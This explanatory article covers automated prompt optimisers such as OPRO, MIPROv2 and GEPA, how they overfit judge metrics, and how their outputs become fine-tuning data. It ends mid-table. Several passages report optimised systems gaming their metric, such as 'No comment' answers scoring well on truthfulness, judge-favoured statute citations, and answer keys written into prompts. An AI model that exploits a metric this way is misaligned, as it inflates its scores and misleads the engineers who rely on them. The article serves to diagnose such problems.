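# When automated prompt optimisers overfit a metric and their outputs become fine-tuning data

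## Prompts, metrics and fine-tuning: what the reader needs to know

Automated prompt optimisation tries to improve a system built on a language model by having software, instead of a person, write and test the instructions. The software tries many wordings, scores the results with a formula or a second language model, and returns the wording with the highest score. Engineers often then use the outputs of that wording to train the same model or a smaller one. If the wording scores well without being any better, the training data may have the same fault, and so may the model trained on it.

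A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what follows the text it has received. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives with a request. Engineers can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights by rewriting the prompt, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for a much shorter time, on examples of the behaviour they want. Rewriting the prompt works with any model, including commercial ones whose weights are secret. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a service through which the model's owner does the training, according to *Optimizers*, a guide from the makers of DSPy, an open-source framework for building and tuning language-model systems.

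### A contract reviewer

A company's lawyers might want software to check the clauses in supplier contracts. The software receives a clause, reports whether something is wrong with it, and explains its finding. One clause gives the supplier "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach, so the word and the figure contradict each other. This is a realistic error, which *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of flawed contracts, includes among its examples of ambiguity. A lawyer has already written a short note saying that the deadline is uncertain because the word and the figure differ. The company will compare the software's explanation with this note, which is called the reference.

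The reviewer calls a language model twice, first to pick out the suspect wording and then to write the explanation. A pipeline like this is a program, and each call is a module with its own prompt. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) uses a longer program that answers factual questions in three modules. Two write search queries for Wikipedia, and the last answers from the passages those searches found.

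A module's prompt usually begins with instructions and may continue with demonstrations, which are worked examples, such as a clause paired with a good explanation. The trace of a run records each module's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. For the "fifteen (30)" clause, the trace contains the clause, the phrase the first module picked out, the second module's reasoning, and the finished explanation.

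### Metrics, judges and thresholds

To improve the reviewer automatically, the company needs a metric, which is a function that turns an output into a number. According to DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization*, most metrics compare the output with a labelled answer, check it against a rule written in code, or use another language model's verdict. A language model that gives such verdicts is called a judge. A comparison in code is enough when the right output is a single word or number, but a good explanation of a contract flaw can take many forms, so people who build such systems use judges. The judges in *Better Call CLAUSE* score explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and legal reasoning.

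Checking only the verdict can mislead badly, though it is simpler. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, tested small models on yes-or-no questions about power-of-attorney documents from the financial industry. A model with 0.6 billion weights answered correctly 76% of the time, but a judge gave its reasoning a score of only 27%.

DSPy includes a judge, SemanticF1, that would suit the contract reviewer well. A language model estimates the explanation's precision *P* (how much of it the reference supports) and its recall *R* (how much of the reference it covers), and the code combines the two:

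$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

During optimisation the judge returns only whether this score reaches a threshold, which is 0.66 by default, according to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*. A small difference in the judge's estimates can therefore change the result. An explanation with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64 and fails, but if the judge had put the recall at 0.6, it would have scored 0.72 and passed.

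With a metric in hand, the whole task fits in one line. Soylu and colleagues write it as

$$\underset{\Theta,\Pi}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(x,m)\in X}\mu\big(\Phi_{\langle\Theta,\Pi\rangle}(x),\,m\big)$$

where *X* is the set of training examples, each with an input *x* (a clause) and some extra information *m* (the lawyer's note). Φ is the program, Π its prompts, Θ its weights and μ the metric. Prompt optimisation changes Π and fine-tuning changes Θ. Nobody can solve the problem exactly. There are far too many possible prompts, and the examples seldom include the right output for the modules in the middle of the program, so every practical method is an approximation.

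The formula maximises the metric, which is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people want. In an example from DSPy's tutorial on metrics, a program writes haikus, and the metric gives 1 to any poem that does not name the season it is about, because a haiku should evoke the season through imagery. A shopping list that does not name the season would also score 1. The tutorial keeps the rule simple on purpose, and DSPy's *where to go next* recommends checking that a metric captures what its users care about before running an optimiser on it.

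Overfitting can happen even with a perfect metric. A system overfits when it does well on the examples engineers used to tune it but worse on new ones. For instance, a demonstration about contradictory deadlines might raise the reviewer's score on a training set with many such clauses but not help with clauses about liability. DSPy's guide to optimisers warns that, as a rule of thumb, tuned demonstrations tend to overfit more than rewritten instructions.

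### From prompt search to fine-tuning

Suppose the lawyers have written notes on 2,300 clauses. The engineers use 300 of the clauses for the prompt search and the other 2,000 to make training data. The chain then has five steps.

1. **Search for a prompt.** The optimiser starts from the engineers' own wording, the seed prompt, and proposes variants with different instructions and demonstrations. It runs the reviewer with each variant on some of the 300 clauses, and the judge scores the explanations.
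2. **Choose the winner.** The optimiser returns the variant with the best average score. This is the optimised prompt.
3. **Run it on many inputs.** With the optimised prompt in place, the reviewer works through the 2,000 remaining clauses and saves a trace for each.
4. **Keep the traces that pass.** A trace filter throws out every trace whose explanation falls below the threshold. Some filters are stricter. Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, kept traces of tool-search tasks only if they passed both a judge and a fixed label (all 233 did), and later fine-tuned models on the kept traces from their training split as a comparison for their own method.
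5. **Fine-tune on them.** Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the outputs in the kept traces. Soylu and colleagues first replaced the optimised prompt in each training example with a plain one, so the model had to learn to produce those outputs without the instructions that had drawn them out.

Soylu and colleagues proposed this combination and called it BetterTogether. DSPy now includes an implementation, usually with a second prompt search after the fine-tuning.

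Step 5 is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of outputs that passed. It does not train on the failures. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new outputs during training, and each one is scored. A good score makes similar outputs more likely, and a bad score makes them less likely.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) describes a real project that resembles the contract reviewer and illustrates steps 3 to 5. To build an open model for Japanese law, Shin ran an existing model on past bar-examination papers and kept 150 answers that matched the official key. Shin left the original prompt in the training examples so that they would match later use. Contract reviews had no answer key, so the same model wrote them with an official commentary as a private reference. In the first batch, 229 of 300 reviews revealed that the model had been given the commentary.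 Users would not supply this commentary with their contracts, so a model trained on those reviews could have learned to cite a document it did not have. Shin discarded the batch, then filtered and rewrote the next one and used 91 of its reviews for training. In a single run, the tuned model scored 3 to 8 points higher on the bar examination, out of 175. On contract review, it found 24% of the points on the graders' checklist, the same as before tuning.

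### Why engineers chain the two stages

The first attraction is more training data. If the seed prompt produces a passing explanation for 40% of the 2,000 clauses and the optimised prompt for 60%, the training set grows from 800 traces to 1,200, and the extra traces probably cover harder clauses. Soylu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, to identify iris species from petal and sepal measurements. With a plain prompt, the model got none of the test flowers right and produced too few correct traces on the training flowers for any fine-tuning. With an optimised prompt, it got 57% of the test flowers right.

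Their results on the Wikipedia questions were more mixed. Mistral 7B answered 23% correctly after fine-tuning on traces from the plain prompt, and 36% after fine-tuning on traces from an optimised one. But the optimised prompt alone had already reached 34%, so the fine-tuning added little. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 47% with the optimised prompt to 43% after the fine-tuning. Some combination of the two methods did best in seven of the nine pairings of model and task, but the researchers wrote that they did not yet understand why both mattered.

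Prompt search also seems to help when reinforcement learning replaces the last steps. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, averaged results over two models and three tasks. Accuracy was 66.3% at the start, 70.0% after prompt optimisation alone, 71.2% after reinforcement learning alone, and 73.4% after prompt optimisation followed by reinforcement learning. They attribute the combined result to the better prompt, which gives the training better outputs to learn from at the outset. Prompt search also took far less compute, at 1.4 hours on one graphics processor against 18.7 hours on two for reinforcement learning.

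Fine-tuning can also make the finished system cheaper to run. An optimised prompt can be long, and the company pays to process it again with every clause. After fine-tuning, a short prompt or none may be enough, and the tuned model can be much smaller than the one that wrote the traces. In DSPy's *Classification Fine-tuning*, a tutorial on sorting bank customers' queries, GPT-4o-mini wrote the traces and a model with 1 billion weights learned from them. The small model classified 51% of the test queries correctly after training on all the traces, and about 86% after training only on those with the right label. GPT-4o-mini itself got 55% right. This was one run on 100 queries with no prompt search, so it is evidence only for the filtering and fine-tuning steps, but it suggests that a trustworthy filter can improve the tuned model a lot.

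Confidentiality is another reason to use a small model in legal work, because documents often can't be sent outside the company and a small model can run on its own machines. Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on reasoning written by GPT-4o, using both imitation and preference training. Its accuracy on the power-of-attorney questions rose from 78% to 92%, about the same as GPT-4o's 91%.

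The case for fine-tuning is weaker when accuracy is the only goal. According to DSPy's guide to optimisers, fine-tuning usually does only slightly better than a good prompt search and sometimes does worse. The guide recommends fine-tuning only once prompt search has stopped helping.

A model trained on another system's outputs can also learn its mistakes. Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation*, a tutorial on training a model to work without its long prompt, has a model label the language of twelve sentences using a prompt of about 245 words. The model labelled Turkish as English and Urdu as Arabic. A copy of the model, trained on those labels without the prompt, made the same two errors on twelve new sentences. The tutorial presents this as copying, and it may well be, but it does not test the copy without the prompt before training, so the copy might already have made those errors.

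A trace filter would have removed both wrong labels if its metric had scored them as wrong. The full chain is a concern because it uses the same metric to choose the prompt and filter the training data, and often to grade the result. Soylu and colleagues used one metric for all three in their experiments, but it compared answers with known correct ones, which leaves less room for error than a judge's opinion. Suppose the judge in the contract reviewer gives higher marks to explanations that cite a statute, whether or not the statute applies. The search will then tend to favour a prompt that requires citations, and the filter will keep traces full of them. The fine-tuned model may learn to cite statutes even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. If the same judge grades that model, its score will rise even though it has become a worse reviewer for the lawyers.

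## How prompt optimisers search against a metric

An optimiser could find the statute-citing prompt by luck after trying many wordings, or quickly because the judge had written that an explanation needed more legal authority. How it gets there depends largely on the information it receives. Some methods use little more than a score for each prompt, while others also use labelled examples, full traces or the judge's written reasons. The papers that introduced the main optimisers tested how they search for prompts and choose a winner, but none fine-tuned a model on the winning prompt's outputs.

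### The common loop

During fine-tuning, software can calculate how to adjust each weight to improve the result. It can't do this for a prompt when the model's weights are secret, so it has to try different wordings and compare their scores. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe a loop that covers most ways of doing this:

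1. Propose a new prompt for one or more of the program's modules.
2. Run the program with that prompt on a batch of examples.
3. Average the metric's scores.
4. Record the result, and use it to guide the next proposal or to decide which prompts to keep.

The average in step 3 is the one in Soylu and colleagues' formula, calculated on one batch of examples while the weights stay fixed. When the budget runs out, the optimiser returns the prompt with the highest score.

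*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) defines the true goal as the highest expected score over all the inputs the prompt might be used on, but the optimiser can only average over the examples it has. If one prompt averages 0.71 on the lawyers' 300 clauses and another averages 0.70, the search picks the first, even if the second would do better on next year's contracts.

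Programs with several modules are harder to optimise because the metric scores only the final output. When the contract reviewer writes a bad explanation, the score doesn't show whether the first module picked the wrong phrase or the second explained the right phrase badly.

### APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder

The first methods for running this loop with language models were simple. Zhou and colleagues' Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) shows a model a handful of inputs with their correct outputs and asks what instruction could have produced those outputs. It collects many candidate instructions, runs each on training examples, and ranks them by how often the output is right. To save computation, it tests every candidate on a small subset first and uses more examples only for those that do well. The researchers also tried generating and scoring variations on the best instructions, but the improvement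 levelled off after about three rounds, so they left this step out of the standard version.

In APE, the model that writes the instructions receives correct answers but no scores. APE uses the metric only afterwards, to choose among finished candidates, but that alone can be enough to favour an exploit. Zhou and colleagues used APE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, and had a judge model rate the answers for truthfulness. Some of the instructions they found scored very well by leading the model to answer "No comment". The researchers noticed the problem because they also measured how informative the answers were.

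*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO, a method that lets the model writing the prompts learn from earlier attempts. OPRO shows the model the best prompts so far, from lowest to highest score, along with a few labelled examples, and asks for a new prompt that will score higher. In one run on school maths problems, the search began with "Let's solve the problem", which got 60.5% of the training problems right. At step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which got 80.2% of the test problems right. "Let's think step by step", a well-known prompt written by people, got 71.8%.

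Small changes in wording made a large difference in these experiments. With the same model, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5% on the test problems. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" combines that prompt with the one that scored 71.8%, yet it scored only 49.4%. A search over many wordings can therefore find big improvements that a person would be unlikely to guess, and reading a prompt is a poor way to judge whether its score is believable.

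By default, OPRO has no separate validation set, so it chooses the winning prompt on the same examples that guided the search. Yang and colleagues reported that training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy on Big-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 reasoning tasks. They defended the design with an experiment on two tasks, where they set aside validation examples and found that validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. They argued that if every prompt overfits by a similar amount, the one with the best training score is still a good choice. This is a reasonable defence of choosing a prompt this way, but the winner's training score can still make the system look much better than it is. To reduce overfitting, they suggested using more training examples and stopping the search earlier.

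*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) replaces the history of scores with a form of evolution. The software keeps a population of units, each of which usually contains two task prompts, which a language model uses one after the other, and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting them. It picks two units, scores them on random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a copy of the winner that the model has altered, usually by following the mutation prompt. One mutation prompt is an instruction to restate the task prompt without using any of its original words. The model sometimes rewrites the mutation prompt too, which changes how the search produces new task prompts.

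Promptbreeder mostly doesn't give the model the prompts' scores, because in early tests the model didn't seem to understand them and just copied existing prompts. One of its nine ways of altering prompts lists them from worst to best but tells the model they run from best to worst, because this made the model's suggestions more varied. Another shows the model reasoning that led to a correct answer and asks it to work out the instruction. Promptbreeder can also add examples of correct reasoning to the prompt. On the same maths benchmark as OPRO, it reached 83.9% with a prompt that was little more than the word "SOLUTION".

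OPRO scores every prompt on one fixed set of examples, while Promptbreeder draws a new batch each time from the whole training set. Changing the batch should make it harder for a prompt to be selected just because it fits a few particular examples, although a weak prompt can still win a comparison because of an easy batch.

### BootstrapFewShot with random search

Demonstrations can also come from the program's own successful runs. BootstrapFewShot, one of DSPy's optimisers, runs a copy of the program, called the teacher, on the training examples and keeps the traces that pass the metric. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* explains the procedure. For the contract reviewer, the teacher would start with some of the lawyers' labelled clauses in its prompt. The software would remove each clause from the prompt before the teacher reviewed it, so that the teacher couldn't copy the answer. If the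 explanation passed the metric, each module's input and output would become a demonstration for that module. By default, the finished prompt contains up to four of these demonstrations, plus ordinary labelled examples to bring the total up to 16. Engineers can also use a stronger model as the teacher.

As Opsahl-Ong and colleagues explain, this method assumes that everything in the trace is correct when the final output scores above the threshold. But the contract reviewer's first module could pick out the wrong phrase and its second module could still write an explanation that passes. The wrong phrase would then appear in the first module's prompt as an example of good work.

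One pass through the training examples may produce a poor set of demonstrations, so random search repeats the process with the examples in different orders and with different numbers of demonstrations. It also tries the program with no demonstrations and with only labelled ones. It keeps the candidate that scores highest on the validation set. If the engineers don't provide a validation set, DSPy uses the training set, so the same example can appear in a prompt as a demonstration and count towards that prompt's score.

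This search adds whole traces that pass the metric to the prompt as demonstrations, including any lucky guesses or exploits they contain, and no language model rewrites anything. DSPy's fine-tuning tool collects its training data in the same way, so a weakness in the metric can affect the demonstrations first and the training data later.

DSPy's documentation warns that "a flaky metric corrupts the family" of optimisers that select traces this way. If a judge gives different verdicts on the same explanation, some of the traces chosen as demonstrations will have passed by chance. The documentation recommends making the metric deterministic where possible, and otherwise using random search with a separate validation set to average out some of the noise. Engineers can also let the teacher try each example several times, but the documentation advises against more than two or three attempts unless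 the metric is very strict, because of the cost. With a noisy judge, every extra attempt also gives a poor explanation another chance to pass.

### MIPROv2

MIPROv2, a later version of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' MIPRO, tunes instructions and demonstrations together. It first collects several sets of demonstrations from passing traces, as BootstrapFewShot does. It then gives a language model summaries of the data and the program's code, along with some of the demonstrations, and prompts it to write several possible instructions for each module.

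The optimiser then has to find the best combination of instructions and demonstrations. If each of the contract reviewer's two modules had ten possible instructions and ten sets of demonstrations, there would be 10,000 combinations. MIPRO searches them with Bayesian optimisation. It tests a combination on a small random batch and uses the result to update a statistical model, which estimates how each instruction and set of demonstrations affects the score. The next combination is then more likely to include the promising choices.

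Scores on a small batch can be misleading, so at regular intervals the optimiser takes the combinations with the best averages and runs them on the full training set. Its final choice must be a combination that has had this full test.

The model that writes the instructions receives the data and the traces, but the search that follows receives only scores. The search can identify which instructions are associated with high scores, but it can't determine why or write better ones in response.

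Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks, mostly with Llama 3 8B, and it did best on five of them. For most tasks, tuning only the demonstrations worked better than tuning only the instructions. Instructions mattered more when the task had rules that a few examples couldn't convey, such as a different answer format for people, dates and places. MIPRO's higher training scores didn't always lead to higher test scores. On iris species identification, MIPRO scored 98% on the training examples and random search scored 95%, but on the test examples MIPRO scored 89% and random search scored 94%.

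### GEPA

A single score leaves out most of what happened in a run. If a program writes code that fails to compile, it may score zero, but the error message shows what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), an optimiser that passes this kind of text to a language model.

GEPA splits the examples into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, it picks a prompt from its pool and runs the program on a few examples from the feedback set. A reflection model then receives the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback. It looks for the cause of each success or failure and writes new instructions for one module. GEPA runs the new version on the same few examples and, if the score improves, tests it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set. The reflection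 model never reads the selection examples, which affect the search only through the scores prompts get on them.

The written feedback can come from a compiler, a list of failed requirements or a person's comments. For the contract reviewer, it would probably be the judge's reasons for its score. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, engineers have to write the metric so that it returns this text along with the score.

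The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA decides which prompt to improve next. Always picking the prompt with the best average can leave the search stuck on one approach. GEPA instead looks for prompts that do best on at least one example. Suppose three versions of the contract reviewer's prompt had these scores:

| Prompt | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
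| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

Prompt A leads on two clauses and B on one, so GEPA would develop A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. It wouldn't develop C, even though C has a better average than B, because C doesn't lead on any clause. B may contain a useful idea about clauses like the second one, and a later version could combine it with what works in A. In tests with the model Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always improving the current leader.

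Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 on six benchmarks. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose from 53.0 to 58.7 with MIPROv2 and to 65.2 with GEPA. The gap between selection and test scores was also smaller for GEPA. The researchers think newer models are better at following instructions and reflecting on mistakes, which could explain why instructions alone now beat a mixture of instructions and demonstrations. With Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 lowered the score on three of the six benchmarks. The largest drop was on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where accuracy fell from 27% to 20%.

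In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GEPA with a smaller Qwen model. It got better at following precise instructions but not at solving AIME problems. They found that the model's answers to the maths problems varied more between attempts than the prompts differed in quality, which makes it hard for a search to find the better prompt.

The method will also make a system worse if the metric rewards worse performance. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and had GEPA look for additions to a prompt that would lower accuracy without contradicting the task. It produced a prompt with irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the placeholder for the answer instead of the answer.

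### What an optimiser can copy or exploit

The methods vary widely in how much information they use and how many prompts they try. The MIPROv2 figures below come from experiments with the original MIPRO. The GEPA figures come from a small run in Lumer, Sen and colleagues' *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026).

| Method | What it uses to write or assemble a prompt | Typical scale |
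|---|---|---|
| APE | Five labelled examples | 50 prompts |
| OPRO | The 20 best prompts with their scores, and three labelled examples | Up to 1,600 prompts, with about 50 to 260 examples behind each score |
| Promptbreeder | Earlier prompts, mostly without scores, and some correct reasoning | 50 units over 20 to 30 generations, with 100 examples behind each score |
| BootstrapFewShot with random search | Full traces that passed the metric, and labelled examples | 16 prompts |
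| MIPROv2 | Summaries of the data and program, and passing traces; then only scores | The equivalent of 20 to 50 passes through a training set of up to 500 examples |
| GEPA | Full traces, scores and written feedback | Seven prompts including the seed, with 24 examples for feedback and 24 for selection |

Every method in the table uses material from the training examples, so each could memorise them. BootstrapFewShot places whole examples in the prompt, where they are easy to see. Memorised examples are harder to spot in GEPA's prompts because they can sit among general advice. Lumer and colleagues point out that an optimiser that reads the training examples can write their answers into its instructions. A prompt that Agrawal and colleagues published, for a system that answers questions from Wikipedia, includes "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as a sample search. That detail presumably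 came from a training question. It does little harm as an illustration, but it wouldn't help with questions about other places.

An optimiser that receives only scores can preserve an exploit, as the "No comment" answers show, but it first has to find the exploit by chance. Written reasons can lead it to one directly. If the contract reviewer's judge comments that an explanation would be more convincing with a statutory reference, GEPA's reflection model may put that advice into the next prompt. GEPA would then keep the change because the score rose, whether or not the statutes applied.

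The judge's reasons help the optimiser make real improvements, so hiding them isn't an obvious solution. Lumer and colleagues used GEPA to improve the citations in an AI research assistant's reports. When the optimiser received separate feedback on each aspect of a citation, the improvement carried over to new topics. When they reduced the feedback to one overall number, the optimised prompts did worse than the original prompt on new topics.

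### What DSPy recommends in 2026

DSPy's current guide to optimisers suggests BootstrapFewShot for a first attempt and random search when the quality of the demonstrations varies. For programs whose instructions and demonstrations both need work, it recommends MIPROv2 or GEPA if the budget allows, since a single run of either can cost hundreds of dollars. If the metric can't give useful written feedback, the guide says MIPROv2 or COPRO may do better than GEPA for the same money. COPRO is a simpler optimiser that rewrites instructions using only their scores. The guide doesn't include APE, OPRO or Promptbreeder among its choices.

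The guide warns that tuned demonstrations chosen from 50 training examples describe those 50 examples and may not help with inputs that look different. It advises favouring instructions when the evaluation set is small or unrepresentative, because a rewritten instruction is more likely to capture a general pattern. For long MIPROv2 runs, DSPy's overview of its optimisers recommends at least 200 examples to prevent overfitting.

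Using more data to choose the winner can also make the comparison fairer. According to DSPy, 30 examples are often enough to be useful, but it recommends aiming for 300 or more. It suggests using 20% of them for training and 80% for validation, which is often the reverse of the split used for neural networks. With the lawyers' 300 clauses, that would leave 60 for writing prompts and 240 for choosing among them. The larger validation set makes a weak prompt less likely to win by luck, but the winner's average on those 240 clauses will still tend to be too high, because the optimiser chose it for scoring best on them.

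## Gains that come from luck or memorised examples

Even with a perfect metric, overfitting can inflate a winning prompt's score in two ways. Part of the score may be selection noise, the luck of picking the best of many noisy scores. The prompt may also contain memorised examples, meaning content that fits particular training cases but doesn't help with new ones. Luck and memorisation leave different patterns when engineers retest the prompt. The studies below cover the prompt search and the tuning of judges, but none of them fine-tuned a model on the winning prompt's outputs.

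### The arithmetic of selection noise

Suppose an optimiser has 16 versions of the contract reviewer's prompt and all of them are equally good. Each would produce a passing explanation for half of all the clauses it could ever meet. The engineers test each version on its own random sample of 250 clauses, and the judge marks each explanation as a pass or a fail. Few versions will score exactly 50%, because some samples happen to be easier than others. The typical size of this chance error, called the standard error, is

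$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{250}} \approx 0.032$$

or about 3.2 percentage points.

The error for any one prompt is as likely to be negative as positive, but the optimiser returns the highest-scoring of the 16 prompts, which probably has a large positive error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average about 1.77 standard errors too high (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). The winner should therefore score about 55.6%, which is 5.6 points too high. The average overestimate would be 3.3 points with four prompts instead of 16, or 2.8 points with 16 prompts and 1,000 clauses for each.

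Real searches compare prompts of different quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of *s* and the chance error is *e*, Hu and Tang's model puts the average exaggeration at

$$\kappa\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where κ is the multiplier for the number of prompts, such as 1.77 for 16. If *s* and *e* are both 3.2 points, the winner leads the average prompt by 7.9 points, and half of that lead is luck. If an optimiser is making small changes to a prompt that already works well, *s* may be much smaller than *e*, and nearly all of the lead is luck.

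### Scoring every prompt on the same cases

Most optimisers test their candidate prompts on the same selection set, so an easy set of clauses raises every prompt's score and doesn't help one prompt beat another. Only the clauses on which the prompts get different results can decide the winner.

Rewrites of one instruction tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, which reduces the part of the chance error that affects the choice between them. For equally good prompts, this part is √(*q*/2*n*), where *n* is the number of cases and *q* is the share on which two prompts get different results. Two unrelated prompts with 50% accuracy would differ on half the cases, which gives the same 3.2 points as before. If the rewrites differed on only 20% of the 250 clauses, the error would be 2.0 points, and the best of 16 would look about 3.5 points too good instead of 5.6.

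The winner's raw score still includes the error that all the prompts share. If the 250 clauses happen to be easy, the seed prompt and the winner might both score several points too high. Comparing the two on the same clauses removes most of this shared error, so the gain over the seed prompt is a better guide than the winner's raw score.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated this luck for four real searches. They took the differences between the selected prompt's and the seed prompt's scores on each case, removed the average gain, and flipped the signs at random to imitate prompts that were no better than the seed. They then kept the best of as many imitation prompts as the search had tested, and repeated this 20,000 times. Two of the searches used GEPA. The others used SkillOpt, which edits a document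 of advice that the model receives with its prompt. The model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and all figures are in points out of 100:

| Search | Candidates | Typical gain from luck alone | Luck exceeds this 5% of the time | Selection gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Wikipedia questions | 9 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, maths | 3 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, Wikipedia questions | 20 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
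| SkillOpt, maths | 20 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

Only GEPA's gain on the maths problems was larger than luck could easily explain, and only that gain mostly held up on the test set. The two gains of 6.0 points also show why the number of candidates matters, because one came from the best of three prompts on 100 problems and the other from the best of 20 on 50.

Even a large selection gain doesn't guarantee a higher test score. When the researchers repeated the SkillOpt search on Wikipedia questions with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, the selection score rose by 15.6 points and the test score fell by 3.2. They recommend using the luck estimate as a warning about small gains, not as a threshold for accepting a prompt.

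### How much luck adds in real searches

Hu and Tang measured the exaggeration by testing winning prompts on 600 cases that the optimisers never used. With 16 cases for selecting prompts, GEPA appeared to raise a small model's score by 38.8 points on sorting questions into 50 types, but the real gain was 19.2. On bank customers' queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 selection cases, the apparent and real gains differed by at most three points on both tasks.

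A larger selection set gave a more accurate score, but it didn't always lead to a better prompt. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 cases as with 256. With 256 cases, each full test of a prompt used much more of the budget, so GEPA found only about three candidates. MIPROv2 did benefit from the larger set on the question-sorting task, where its real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. With 16 cases on the bank queries, it chose prompts that averaged 1.6 points worse than the seed prompt, although their selection scores showed a gain of 5.0 points.

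The formula also tends to underestimate the exaggeration for GEPA. In searches where the exaggeration was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA uses the selection set throughout the search, while the formula covers a single choice on fresh cases.

The simplest way to remove the bias is to test the seed prompt and the winning prompt on cases not used in the search. Hu and Tang tried this with models that rewrote their own instructions over many rounds. With 16 selection cases, the apparent gains were 10.8 points too high on average. Testing both prompts on 64 unused cases removed this average error, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. Confirming a gain of two or three points would take several hundred cases.

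Testing the winning prompt on new cases measures only that prompt. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that people often want to know how well a prompt would do, on average, if they ran the same search again and used whatever it returned. Their method, SIREN, answers a narrower version of this question. It starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts from a finished search and a separate pool of cases. It splits the pool many times, each time using one part to decide which prompts to favour and the other to measure them, and averages the results. Within a split, no case is used for both, so luck that helped a prompt get chosen doesn't raise its score.

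### How prompts memorise examples

After SkillOpt's search on maths problems, its advice document contained some useful general strategies. Giummarra and colleagues also found that it included a fact about distances in a regular octahedron and a special case for a right triangle with sides of 8, 15 and 17, both evidently taken from particular training problems.

An instruction can be specific without being memorised. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an account of running prompt optimisers on contract review and other work, suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the evaluation set. For example, a contract reviewer might have a rule against terms longer than 24 months. The rule passes this test if the limit comes from the company's written policy, but fails if the optimiser inferred it because three failing contracts happened to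 have longer terms. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a person reading the prompt may need to find out where the rule came from.

Luck and memorisation should produce different results when engineers test the prompt again. A prompt that contains useful memorised answers should keep doing unusually well on the training questions those answers cover, however many times engineers run it, but lose that advantage on other questions. A prompt that scored well by luck should show roughly its true gain on both the training questions and any fresh sample of similar cases.

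### The deep-research study

Lumer and colleagues compared these predictions in their study of an AI research assistant that answers questions from a fixed collection of news articles and cites its sources. GEPA rewrote two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans the work and one for a researcher that searches the articles. Any report with the wrong answer scores zero. Otherwise, the score combines four checks on the citations: whether the cited page exists, is relevant, and supports the claim, and whether the numbering is correct. Language models judge relevance and support.

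GEPA used 24 tasks for search and 24 for selection, each set covering 12 topics. The final test set had 500 tasks covering 254 topics, and no topic appeared in more than one set. The best of the seven candidates raised the selection score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test set, it raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The improvement was real, but the gain on the selection tasks was about two and a half times the gain on the test set.

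The new prompts contained some sensible general rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation, and checking that the cited page supports it. But 48% of the words were an answer key listing training questions with their answers and sources. It included the number of languages one AI model supports and the date of a central bank's policy. Several of its answers didn't match the official ones.

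It is unclear whether the answer key inflated the selection score. Across the seven candidates, the score tended to be higher when the key took up more of the prompt, with a correlation of 0.83. But GEPA added the useful rules in the same series of rewrites, so the correlation can't show which of them raised the score. The selection tasks also covered different topics from the search tasks, so the key shouldn't have contained their answers.

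To test the key directly, the researchers ran the original and winning prompts, without further optimisation, on the 24 training questions and 96 new questions about the same 12 topics.

| Questions | Number | Gain over the original prompt |
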